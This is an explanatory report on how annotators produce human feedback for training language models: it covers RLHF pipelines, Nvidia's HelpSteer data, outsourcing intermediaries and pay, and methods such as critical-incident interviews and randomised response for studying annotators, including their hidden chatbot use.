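# Learning from the annotators who produce human feedback for AI training

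## How human feedback is produced and what annotators can see

Human feedback in AI training means people's judgements of what a model has produced, such as which of two answers is better, whether an answer breaks a rule, or how a good answer would have read. Developers use these judgements to shape how language models behave. These models are the programs behind chatbots, and they learn to continue a passage from very large amounts of text. People paid to make the judgements are called annotators, though companies also call them raters, labellers, taskers or AI trainers. "Data worker" is a wider term that includes content moderators, who screen posts on social networks, and people who stand in for AI systems or check them. Much of the research on data workers concerns image labelling and moderation, and its findings may not apply to people who compare essays.

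The best-known way to use the judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026) divides it into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A developer first trains a language model to follow users' questions. The developer then collects people's preferences and uses them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs those people would prefer. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model. Lambert illustrates the effect with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, before any such training, gave George W. Bush's name and continued with scraps of web text, including a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and related training, gave his name and dates in office, then stopped.

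Annotators join the process at the second step. The model can learn from them only what the task lets them express about good and bad answers.

### One comparison, step by step

Developers rarely publish how they run that step. One exception is Nvidia, a chip maker that also trains language models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company collected 40,476 preference comparisons (tasks in which an annotator says which of two model answers is better) and trained reward models on them.

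Nvidia was the client here, meaning it ordered the annotation and set the rules. Its team took real questions from two public collections of chatbot conversations and had two different models, from a pool of 17, answer each one. Nvidia gave annotators written guidelines for judging, which required them to mark down answers in the wrong language and, for programming questions, to check whether the code had enough comments. It encouraged them to search the internet and forbade them to use a chatbot.

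Two outside companies recruited and managed Nvidia's annotators. Scale AI, a US data company, handled those who judged general, scientific and programming questions, and Translated handled those who worked in 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. Each annotator saw a conversation with two possible final answers, chose one of six grades ranging from the first answer being much better to the second being much better (or declared neither valid), and wrote a justification of 10 to 50 words. Three to five annotators judged each comparison independently.

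*HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes an earlier Nvidia dataset also annotated through Scale AI, gives more detail on how the annotations were checked. Each one went through at least two human reviews as well as automated tests, and Scale AI removed the work of annotators whom it deemed "untrusted" or who kept disagreeing with others.

Nvidia also filtered the newer dataset. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements on each comparison that were closest together. If those three were more than two points apart, they dropped the comparison. Otherwise, they averaged the three and rounded the result. Suppose five annotators give +2, +2, +1, −1 and −3, where a positive number favours the second answer. This method keeps the first three, which average 1.67, and records +2, meaning that the second answer is better. The annotator who gave −3 thought the first answer was much better. That person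 may have misread the question, or may have been the only one of the five to look up the key claim, but the recorded score is the same either way. Nvidia also deleted every comparison that any annotator had marked as having no valid answer, which was the strongest complaint an annotator could make.

The remaining data is used to train the reward model. Lambert explains that this is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a question and an answer into a single number. Training pushes the number for the preferred answer above the number for the rejected one. At this stage, developers commonly reduce annotators' ratings of how strongly they preferred an answer to a plain win or loss. Nvidia's best reward model scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a test of how well reward models pick the better answer, which was about ten points above earlier results.

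Wang and colleagues also report an inter-annotator agreement of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They credit this partly to careful recruitment and partly to the filtering. The figure is therefore a fair measure of agreement among the judgements that remained after filtering, but a poor guide to how often annotators initially disagreed. For the earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2* describes initial agreement as low.

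### What developers buy in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic still uses crowd workers to make comparisons of this kind. According to the system card it issued with Claude Opus 4.8, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that compares companies' published terms, Anthropic engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour).

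Price has changed the mix of human and AI feedback, though. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgement by an AI model costs less than a cent. This gives developers a strong reason to use models for easy items and people for hard ones. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little systematic bias, while machine judgements are consistent but can have systematic errors. He regards the exact division of labour as unsettled.

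Some developers pay annotators to correct answers. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), a companion to the comparison dataset, three to five annotators per task commented on how helpful an answer was. Nvidia's team merged the comments, and a separate pool of annotators rewrote the answer with only those comments to guide them.

Rubrics are the newer product. A rubric is a list of criteria for one question, usually with weights. A judge, most often another model, scores an answer against the criteria, and the score serves as a reward in training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) used human-written rubrics averaging 10.4 criteria for everyday questions and 18 for expert problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. Models can write rubrics more cheaply, but *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) cites a measured accuracy gap of roughly 27 percentage points between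 human-written and model-written rubrics when the same judge applies both. If that figure holds up, it explains why developers still pay people to write rubrics.

Expert-written tasks are the most expensive kind of human feedback to produce. *ProfBench* (2025) is a set of 80 professional problems for testing models, written by 38 annotators from eight countries with doctorates, MBAs or equivalent experience. For each task, one annotator wrote the question and 15 to 60 criteria, then judged models' answers against them, which took 10 to 20 hours in total. Hourly pay was often higher than in full-time jobs in the same fields. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. *ProfBench* presents this as evidence of high standards, and it may be, but the percentage would also be this high if the instructions were vague and the experts learned what reviewers wanted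 only when their work was sent back.

The term "annotator" now covers both a person who clicks on the better of two chatbot answers and a finance professional who spends two days on a single test item. An expert who writes a rubric records much more information than someone who picks a grade from −3 to +3.

### Employment, task pay and the firms in between

Clients nearly always reach annotators through another company. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, published by the Dutch research organisation SOMO in March 2026, Silva counted at least 30 intermediaries that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Silva worked from media reports, union statements and company publications, so the true number is probably higher; in 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to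 disclose which annotation services they used. For the whole sector, the report cites a figure from Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies, of almost 500 companies active in AI data collection and labelling.

These firms organise the work in two main ways. An outsourcing company hires annotators, who often work shifts in an office, and sells their work to clients. Silva puts Appen, TELUS Digital and Sama in this group. A platform hands out tasks online and pays by the task or project, usually classing its annotators as independent contractors. Silva's examples are Clickworker, Mercor and Scale AI. She notes that annotators on these platforms get paid only if the client accepts their work.

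Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, interviewed a salaried employee, a Kenyan woman whom the article calls Grace. She worked nights in Nairobi for Sama, which supplied trainers for Meta's AI systems, including the ones in its Ray-Ban glasses, and she earned 30,000 Kenyan shillings (about 230 dollars) a month before tax. In April 2026 Sama made her and more than 1,000 colleagues redundant after Meta ended its engagement there. AFP (2025) spoke to a platform worker, Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín who labels data from home for five platforms at 5 to 25 US cents a task. None of the platforms is obliged to give her more work.

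The two models overlap in practice. Appen, which Silva lists as an outsourcing company, calls its workers "contributors" and told SOMO that it pays them at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. Scale AI told SOMO that contributors on its Remotasks platform choose when and how much they work, and that safeguards keep their earnings at or above the local minimum.

Contracts also pass through additional intermediaries. Arends describes work that goes through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens, before it reaches the workers. The same happens within rich countries. In the US, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the non-profit TechEquity found data workers employed through "complex webs of contractors". The German development agency GIZ (2026) argues that, under this structure, a company earns money from the data in one place while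 legal responsibility for the working conditions lies in another.

An annotator's question about an unclear rule has to pass through every intermediary to reach the person who wrote the rule, and the intermediaries have mixed reasons for passing it on. According to Silva, a single client can account for 14 to 48 per cent of an intermediary's revenue. Such an intermediary may prefer to deliver clean numbers rather than complaints about the client's guidelines. Lambert, who writes from the buyer's side, describes nearly the reverse for smaller or newer clients. They struggle to get a place in the queue, and data companies have failed to deliver what they had contracted until the buyer threatened legal or financial action. Neither relationship is an obvious channel for an annotator's doubts, though some questions do get through. During the work on *HelpSteer2*, Nvidia and Scale AI clarified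 several borderline cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when the user's own instructions are unclear.

### Who sees what

Annotators see one item at a time, but over weeks they work through hundreds or thousands. They see where the guidelines give no answer or contradict themselves, how the time a task needs compares with the time allowed, and which judgements are rejected. They also learn things that annotation forms don't cover, such as which kinds of wrong answer look right at normal reading speed and which rules reviewers enforce or ignore. They may know that the middle of the scale is the safe choice for a doubtful item, because nobody gets into trouble for it. Knowledge that people use in their work but seldom state or write down is called tacit knowledge. Much of what annotators know in this way concerns failure modes, the recurring ways in which the task, the guidelines, the quality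 checks or the model produce wrong results.

The client sees totals, delivery dates, agreement scores, and later the effect on its model. Wang and colleagues found that judgements in the data from Scale AI clustered around a clear "better" for one side or the other, while those in the data from Translated clustered around a tie. They suggested that Scale AI "might explicitly or implicitly train annotators" to judge more strongly, or that the multilingual questions might be easier, which would leave less difference between the answers. They could not tell from the judgements alone which explanation was right. A few annotators from each company could probably have said whether their trainers discouraged hedging.

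How much a client can see about individual annotators varies by contract. By Grace's account, Meta's own software at Sama recorded everything from bathroom breaks to daily output, while her employer kept only the attendance record. Such a log can show that an annotator slowed down on a given day, but it doesn't record the reason.

The intermediary has the closest contact with both sides. It trains the annotators, answers their questions and runs the reviews, so it probably has the best overview of where the guidelines fail, but it also has the most to lose from publishing what it knows.

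Some developers have begun to collect this knowledge deliberately. In *APTER* (2026), a method for training with rubrics, experts review cases in which they disagree with the automatic judge and decide whether the model's answer was bad, the judge scored it wrongly, the rubric for that question was flawed, or the general criteria behind the rubrics were flawed. Each diagnosis leads to a different repair. An ordinary preference comparison doesn't record such a diagnosis unless the annotator includes it in the written justification, and the client learns of it only if someone there reads the justification.

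Annotators cannot know a good deal about the process they work in, and their testimony should be read with this in mind. They often do not know who the client is. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) reports that even people who sell selfies and films of their own homes as training data frequently do not know who the buyer is. Their work is data collection rather than feedback, but the platforms and the secrecy are much the same. Annotators who work independently, as Nvidia required, also do not see how others voted on the same item, so they cannot tell whether a judgement passed the filter.

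Annotators also cannot tell whether their work was used to train a model. Lambert describes a typical small contract, worth around half a million dollars, in which the data arrives in weekly batches over six weeks. Clients expect to discard more of the early batches, and he thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of such data never reaches a final model. An annotator can reliably report that a rule was impossible to apply, or that everyone on the team guessed, but cannot observe whether the guessing caused a chatbot's mistakes. Outsiders cannot check this either, because developers do not publish comparisons of their annotator instructions with the finished model's behavior.

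### What publications record

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) checked how much of the missing information can be recovered from the research literature. It examined 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 in the main conferences and one journal of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with language. The papers contained 2,667 separate annotation tasks, and the study recorded which details each paper gave.

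| Detail | Share of annotation tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items annotated | 86.0% |
| Annotation guidelines released | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

Reporting has improved. The share of tasks with no information on whether annotators were paid fell from 62.5% in 2018–2021 to 36.7% in 2022–2025. Papers that use people to evaluate models often base their main claims on those evaluations, but they report less than papers that build datasets.

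Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, extracted the data from the papers. On a hand-checked sample of 41 papers, it matched the agreed answers about as well as human readers matched one another. Agreement was only moderate in both cases, partly because the papers are vague. The team found its papers by searching for terms such as "human evaluation", so the rates, if anything, make the field as a whole look better than it is. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also point out that training may have taken place even when a paper doesn't mention it.

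These percentages understate the gap for anyone trying to learn from annotators. The review's 26 categories include pay, demographics and the number of items per person, but not who employed the annotators, how long they had for each item, or how much of their work was rejected. A paper could report every category and still leave out most of what an annotator would mention first. For example, Wang and colleagues name the intermediaries for Nvidia's dataset, publish the guidelines, and give the number of annotators and their countries, but they still had to guess why two groups of annotators used the same scale differently. These are also only the published cases, and the datasets behind most commercial chatbots have no paper at all.

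### Four ways to ask

That leaves asking the people who do the work, and researchers have four main ways of going about it.

In a survey, researchers ask many people the same questions so that they can count and compare the answers. A survey can show how common a problem is, but only if the researchers thought to ask about it.

In a one-on-one interview, the researcher can follow up on unexpected answers, which makes interviews useful for discovering failure modes. But interviews depend on what annotators can remember and put into words, and on what they dare to say, since many have signed non-disclosure agreements.

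Ethnography is prolonged observation of people in their own setting, usually combined with interviews. An observer who sits beside annotators for weeks can see habits the annotators no longer notice, so ethnography is the best of the four methods for studying tacit knowledge. It also requires a company willing to give the observer access.

In a workers' inquiry, the people who do the work carry out the research themselves or with academics. They already know the vocabulary and the tricks, can reach colleagues who would not talk to a stranger, and have a stake in the findings.

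Researchers often combine surveys and interviews. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 in depth to explain the survey results. Triangulation means checking a claim against different kinds of sources, such as interviews, documents and data. Annotators' accounts need this checking most when they make claims about the model, not just the task.

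## How to ask annotators about a rating task: a worked example

In this invented example, an annotator works from home for a platform. She sees a user's question to a chatbot and two answers, and has three minutes to choose the more accurate one. If she takes longer, the platform pays her nothing for the item. The user wants to know whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets. According to answer A, which has five tidy paragraphs with headings, it is safe with all of them. According to answer B, which is two sentences long, ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of these medicines, so the user should ask a pharmacist. Answer B is right, but the annotator has no medical training and would need about five minutes to check.

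She chooses A. The client receives one more vote for A, without her reason. A researcher who wants the reason can ask her, watch her work or present the item to a group, and each approach reveals something different. The task and the annotators' replies below are invented.

### A general question and a question about one item

If a researcher asks "Are the guidelines clear?", the annotator will probably say "mostly, yes", which gives the researcher nothing to follow up. Her reply would be true, because the instruction to choose the more accurate answer is clear. But she has to average over hundreds of items to give it, and saying "no" would sound like either a complaint about the client or an admission that she hasn't understood the job.

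The researcher then asks her to describe the last item where she thought one answer was right but expected the other to be accepted. She remembers the ibuprofen item, where she suspected that B was right because a pharmacist had once warned her father about the same combination. But reviewers had twice sent back her work when she chose the shorter answer, so with forty seconds left she picked A. The researcher now knows that she suppressed relevant knowledge and that she follows an unwritten rule about length, which she learned from the two rejections.

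This is a critical-incident question. The technique grew out of a wartime programme in which psychologists selected and classified aircrew for the US Army Air Forces, and Flanagan (1954) gave it its standard form in *The critical incident technique*. *The Critical Incident Technique in Job Behavior Research* recommends it for capturing how employees interpret the setting they work in. Researchers have also used it to uncover tacit knowledge, for instance by asking 27 consultant surgeons about memorable cases to identify skills beyond the purely technical.

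Asking about "the last item" discourages the annotator from choosing the most outrageous one. The interviewer should first ask whether there has been such an item, and should also ask for the last item on which the guidelines worked well, so that the study doesn't collect only failures. Useful follow-up questions are about the event itself: what was on the screen, how much time was left, what she did next, whether anyone commented afterwards. If she has signed a non-disclosure agreement, she may not be free to describe a real item, even with the drug and the wording changed. Before the interview starts, the researcher needs to settle what the annotator can safely discuss.

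What the question can't establish is frequency. An annotator may have met one item like this in a thousand, or forty last week.

### Watching her work and think aloud

The annotator can only describe what she noticed, so the researcher also sits beside her or watches a shared screen while she judges, and asks her to say whatever goes through her mind. She might say, "A looks complete. Headings, good. Safe with all of them. All? Let me search. No, that's an advert. One minute. Fine, A." The researcher sees that she spent seventy seconds on a search that led nowhere, read B only once and never opened the guidelines. She probably wouldn't mention any of this in an interview, because the item seems ordinary to her.

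Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) supplied the theory behind the method. It argues that people who think aloud put into words the information they are attending to in short-term memory, and that speaking changes their thinking only if the instructions make them report things they would not otherwise have attended to. The observer should therefore say "keep talking" and not "why did you do that?". Their 1998 paper, *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, contrasts thinking aloud with describing and explaining one's thinking. An annotator who is asked to explain her choice may construct a respectable reason, such as that A covered more of the question.

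Reports made during a task also tend to be fuller than reports made afterwards. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis (2000)* found that thinking aloud during a decision yielded more material and more insight into the steps that led to it. In a separate experiment with four dissimilar tasks, reports given afterwards contained substantial forgetting or fabrication in every task. But thinking aloud in that experiment generally slowed people down and changed their accuracy in simple addition and in choosing between two gambles.

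The extra seconds are a serious problem for a task with a three-minute limit, because they could cost the annotator her pay or push her into guessing on items she would otherwise have finished. The researcher can use a practice copy of the task, pay her for the session regardless of the timer, and have her do half the items in silence. If her choices differ between the silent and spoken items, speaking is affecting her work. But a practice copy also removes the fear of losing money, which may be what drives her choice of A.

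### A group walk through disputed items

For the third technique, the researcher invites five annotators to discuss items on which judgements differed. Each writes down a choice alone before anyone speaks, so that the most confident person doesn't decide for everyone. Then each explains how they reached their choice.

On the ibuprofen item, three annotators choose A and two choose B. One who chose B is a former nurse who spotted the error at once. The other knows nothing about ibuprofen but always prefers the answer that sends the user to a professional, a habit from an earlier project. An agreement score would count these two as a match. One annotator who chose A thought it was more accurate because it contained nine correct statements and one dangerous mistake, while B contained only two statements. The group has found that "more accurate" can refer to the number of correct claims or to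 the worst error, and that the guidelines don't specify which. The client could fix this by adding one sentence to the guidelines.

A client can pick disputed items from its own records, and an outsider can use research datasets in which several people judged the same item. *Diverging Preferences (2024)*, which studies disagreements among preference annotators, used MultiPref, with 189 annotators recruited through the research platform Prolific, and Nvidia's HelpSteer2, with roughly 1,000. With items from such a dataset, a group can discuss a real disagreement without anyone sharing confidential work. The annotators averaged about 225 examples each in MultiPref and 75 in HelpSteer2, so they may have had little time to develop habits. Long-serving annotators could read the same items quite differently.

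A group discussion is a poor way to find out whether annotators guess, because people are reluctant to admit it to colleagues and very unlikely to admit it with a supervisor present.

### Finding annotators without a list

A researcher needs a list of the workforce to draw a random sample. Intermediaries have lists of their own workers but seldom share them, so researchers advertise in forums, go through unions, or ask participants to suggest others. Each method over-represents some workers. Forums attract people with something to say, unions reach their members and contacts, and participants suggest friends, who often work for the same firm.

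The usual fix is to start with several people who don't know one another, limit how many participants each can recruit, and set quotas for characteristics that could affect the answer. For the ibuprofen task, these would include medical training, how long the person has done the job, and whether they still do it.

For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers who collect data from crowd workers. They recruited openly through social media, mailing lists, personal contacts and emails to authors. Of the 401 people who visited the survey page, only 162 finished, even though they had little to fear, and 155 responses were usable. More than half of the respondents worked in Europe, and the team regards the results as representative mainly of researchers in natural language processing. The true response rate is unknown because nobody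 knows how many people saw the invitation and ignored it.

Some respondents to paid online surveys may also not be separate people. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants came from closely related internet addresses, which may be a sign of coordination, compared with none on Prolific. A researcher who pays anyone claiming to be an annotator should therefore ask something that only an annotator on the project could easily answer, such as what appears on the screen when the timer runs out.

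### From transcripts to findings

Suppose the researcher ends up with twelve interview transcripts. Coding them means attaching short labels to passages, such as "ran out of time", "chose the longer answer" or "predicted the reviewer", so that the researcher can compare similar passages. Xu and Malkin used a careful version of this method for one open question in their survey. Two researchers read the responses and each drew up a list of codes. They merged the lists, coded all the responses again independently, and reached an agreement of 0.65 on a coefficient designed for items that can carry several codes. They then discussed the conflicts until they agreed on everything, so the useful figure is the 0.65, which measures their agreement before that discussion.

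Velutharambath and colleagues coded 127 free-text replies. Two authors found 26 themes by hand. A language model, Qwen 3.5, contributed two more but split many themes into near-duplicates that the authors had to clean up. One author then labelled all the replies, so readers have no measure of how consistently the labels were applied. Using a language model to code interviews with annotators calls for extra caution, because sending a transcript to an outside AI service may expose someone who spoke in confidence.

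In the invented study, nine of the twelve annotators say that the timer pushes them towards the longer answer. The researcher looks for contrary cases by examining the other three. Two are former nurses who recognise most errors within a minute. The third runs out of time as often as anyone but picks the shorter answer, and his work goes to a different reviewer. So annotators learn the preference for length from rejections, not from the timer, and fall back on it when time is short. A client that extended the limit to five minutes without changing the reviewing might therefore see little improvement.

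The researcher then sends the participants a short summary. They may reply that length wasn't exactly what mattered and that reviewers like headings, or that the rule changed in March. They can also ask the researcher to remove details that would identify them. Their corrections are valuable for understanding how the work is done, but their approval of the summary doesn't prove anything about the model.

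To triangulate, the researcher checks the claim against documents and data that could contradict it. The researcher can look for any mention of length in the guidelines and read rejection notices to see what reviewers objected to. If the client shares its records, the researcher can also check whether choices made in the last thirty seconds favour the longer answer more than early choices do, as they should if the claim is true. Because hard items take longer, the researcher has to compare early and late judgements of the same item. If the pattern is missing, the annotators may have overestimated it, or the client's filter may have removed the hurried judgements.

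### Chatbots and other hidden practices

Suppose the annotator sometimes pastes both answers into a chatbot to ask which is better. She is unlikely to tell an interviewer, because she could lose her job. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published in September by the news site 404 Media, reported that multiple contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their work for using AI. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* adds details from the investigation, which drew on internal documents and interviews. One contractor said that colleagues use AI "all the time". Reviewers are told not to use detection software, which the guidelines call unreliable, and not to tell annotators why they suspect them. Another contractor, who had worked for several firms, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately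 picking the worst output.

HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* retells *New Scientist*'s interviews with AI trainers, and one interview shows how a trainer can start relying on a chatbot. A woman the article calls Carol first used one to check her work against the guidelines, because she was terrified of losing her income. After that, it became easier to run everything through a chatbot. An interviewer who asked her only about cheating might not have learned that the guidelines were a cause.

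An annotator who secretly consults a chatbot on a comparison task could pass its preferences into the data, and the client would record them as human. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) openly gave some of 410 annotators suggestions from a language model on subjective labelling tasks. These annotators tended strongly to adopt the suggestions, which changed the distribution of labels. They felt more confident but worked no faster. Language models graded against the resulting labels scored significantly higher.

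Measured rates of chatbot use vary widely. The best-known early figure comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), in which 44 Mechanical Turk workers wrote 46 summaries of medical abstracts around 1 June 2023. A classifier trained to separate human summaries from ChatGPT's classified between 33% and 46% of them as machine-written, depending on the confidence threshold. A month later, a larger team repeated the task with 168 people on Prolific and estimated a rate of 33% to 35% (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*).

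These figures are now historical. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* puts the share at about 9% of 928 Prolific participants for May to July 2025. It relies on keystroke records, which reveal text that nobody could have typed. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk in the same five-minute survey. Each group had about 50 participants, so the 8% is only four people, but sampling error could not explain such a large gap.

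The lower figures for Prolific in 2025 don't show that crowd workers there have given up chatbots, because the studies used different tasks and detection methods. Summarising a medical abstract is tedious and a chatbot does it well, while a survey about drones takes a few minutes and asks for opinions. Even common-sense signs of chatbot use are not clearly reliable. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed chatbot use, 28 cited suspiciously fast completion. But Xu and Malkin's suspected users took longer than the other participants, with a median of about ten minutes against six, although that difference could be due to chance.

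Software agents that fill in surveys with no person involved are a newer worry. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, cites detection rates of 1% or less outside Mechanical Turk. He has a commercial interest in a low number, and the two sets of tests may not detect the same things, so the true rate is still uncertain.

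None of these studies measured preference comparisons. When annotators use a chatbot for summaries or survey replies, they leave pasted text behind. But if an annotator asks a chatbot about the ibuprofen item and then clicks on A, only the click is recorded, so someone has to ask her whether she used one.

### Asking with a die

Asking annotators directly whether they used a chatbot works badly, and it seems to work worst where chatbots are banned. In their second study, with 720 people on Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues told some participants directly not to use a chatbot and gave others no instruction. Among those who faced no technical obstacles, the classifier's estimate of chatbot use was 27.6% without the instruction and 24.0% with it, while the share who admitted using ChatGPT fell from 15.8% to 3.0%. The groups were small, at about 80 people each, but the ban seems to have reduced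 admissions far more than use. Across the whole study, strict checks caught 31 people, of whom 11 admitted it.

Promising people that they won't be penalized for admitting AI use has limited effect. Xu and Malkin told participants that the answer would not affect their pay, and none of 150 people on Prolific reported using AI, even those whom the keystroke data had flagged. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of around 800 Prolific participants, who were promised that admitting AI use would not affect their eligibility for future studies. About a third said they had at some time used AI for open-ended survey questions. Past use is probably easier to admit than use in the current survey.

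Randomised response protects each person's answer by adding noise from a chance device that the interviewer cannot see. *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique* (Blair, Imai and Zhou, 2015) traces the idea to a 1965 proposal by Warner. In one version, each annotator privately rolls a die before answering a question such as "Last week, did you ask a chatbot to choose between two medical answers?" Whatever the truth, she says yes if she rolls a 1 and no if she rolls a 6. On any other roll she answers truthfully, so the interviewer cannot tell whether a yes is her true answer or the result of rolling a 1.

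The researcher cannot tell who used a chatbot but can still estimate how many did. One sixth of the replies are forced yeses, and four sixths are truthful:

yes rate = 1/6 + (2/3) × true share

Solving for the true share gives 3/2 × (yes rate − 1/6). If 30% of annotators say yes, the estimate is 3/2 × (0.300 − 0.167), or 20%.

The noise from the die makes the estimate less precise. With 160 respondents, as in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, the standard error (how far an estimate typically strays by chance) of the yes rate is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 160), or about 3.6 points. Multiplying by 3/2 gives about 5.4 points for the estimate of the true share. Truthful answers to a direct question would have a standard error of √(0.20 × 0.80 / 160), or about 3.2 points. The 95% range is therefore roughly 9% to 31% with the die, compared with 14% to 26% for direct answers. Matching the precision of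 direct answers with the die would take about 470 respondents.

But the comparison assumes that people answer the direct question truthfully. If the true share of chatbot users is 20% and only half of them admit it, the direct survey will give an estimate of about 10%, and the small standard error won't reveal the bias. With 160 respondents and the same true share, the die method has a smaller typical error than the direct question once more than about a quarter of chatbot users would deny using one. In Veselovsky and colleagues' study, nearly two thirds of the people caught by the strict checks (20 of 31) denied it.

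Some evidence from politics suggests that indirect methods recover hidden behaviour. Zhou (2019) lists a survey in Nicaragua in which 2.4% of people admitted to vote buying when asked directly, while an indirect method gave an estimate of 24.3%. The higher estimate isn't necessarily more accurate. A referendum in Mississippi offers a firmer check because there was an official count, and direct questions underestimated the "no" vote by more than 20 percentage points.

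The protection is also weaker than it looks. If the true share is 20%, an annotator who says yes has a 56% chance of being a chatbot user. An employer that saw individual replies would learn a good deal, so the survey must still be anonymous. Some people will also say no even when the die requires a yes, because saying yes feels like confessing. If one respondent in ten always says no, the yes rate falls from 30% to 27% and the estimate from 20% to 15.5%. A practice round on a harmless question helps people understand the rules. Respondents should roll their own die, since they have little reason to trust one on the researcher's web page.

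The same design can also measure how often annotators guess when the timer is about to run out. It doesn't explain why they guess, so the interviews are still needed.

### Objections to annotators' accounts

The main weakness of the critical-incident interview is that it relies on memory. People recall recent and dramatic items more easily, and they fill gaps with what usually happens. It helps to interview annotators soon after a shift and to ask about a specific item instead of a typical one. Annotators can also keep brief notes that contain no confidential content, such as "short answer seemed right, chose long, 40 seconds left". These steps can't recover an incident that the annotator never recognised as one, so some observation is also worthwhile.

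An annotator who is angry about losing pay has a motive to blame the timer, but she may still be right, and people who have lost money over a rule often know exactly how it works. The interviewer can ask for details that anger doesn't alter, such as the wording of the rejection and what happened on the next item, and then check whether annotators who like the job describe the same pattern. Admissions against the speaker's own interest, such as the contractor's account of picking the worst output on purpose, also deserve some weight, although an anonymous source can exaggerate misconduct as well as mistreatment.

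Participants may also say what they think the interviewer wants to hear. If the interviewer opens with "does the time limit harm accuracy?", a polite participant can guess the expected answer. It's better to ask how the last item went and see whether she brings up the timer herself. In a survey, half of the respondents can get the statement "three minutes is usually enough" and half its opposite. A large difference between the two groups' apparent views would mean that people are agreeing with whatever they read. Participants may also try to please their employer if they suspect that the interviewer reports to it, and changing the wording will not fix that. An interviewer from outside the firm who can show where the recordings go is more likely to get candid answers.

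Hearing only from volunteers is the hardest problem to fix, and it can bias results in either direction. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) covers a Prolific study that found little sign of this, but Prolific had recruited people with high approval ratings. A political scientist who declined to collaborate pointed to Prolific's financial stake and noted that outsiders could not test its detection tool. Studies of annotators may be biased the other way if people with complaints are more eager to talk.

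The share of respondents who report a problem could be far from the true share if many annotators don't reply. Suppose 400 annotators receive an invitation, 160 reply, and 80 of those, or half, say they guess when time runs short. If none of the 240 who didn't reply guess, the true share is 20%; if all of them do, it is 80%. The researcher can narrow this range by sending reminders, paying people to take part, and offering a two-question version to those who refuse the long one. If recruitment was open and nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, the researcher can't calculate the range and should report what happens without claiming how often. The client may still be able to act on such a report. For example, two rejection notices for correct short answers would be enough to show that its reviewers need new instructions, regardless of how the annotators who shared them were recruited.

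## Developers who asked their own annotators

A few developers have surveyed their own annotators, whom they can reach without searching forums or unions. Developers also have the tasks, guidelines and judgements, so they can check the replies. But they decide, directly or through an intermediary, whether the people replying get more work.

### Two surveys from 2022

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. The contractors wrote sample answers and gave their preferences by ranking four to nine outputs for the same request.

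OpenAI sent its annotators a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied, a little under half of the team. Judging by the published percentages, all 19 agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, 18 found the task enjoyable and engaging, 17 thought the pay was fair, and all 19 were glad they had done it. Six agreed that the task was repetitive, and seven disagreed. Some also said they appreciated how helpful and communicative the researchers had been.

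The survey's five statements didn't cover how often annotators guessed or which instructions had caused trouble, although the researchers mention amending some that were "confusing or inconsistent". OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The survey results don't show whether that switch confused anyone.

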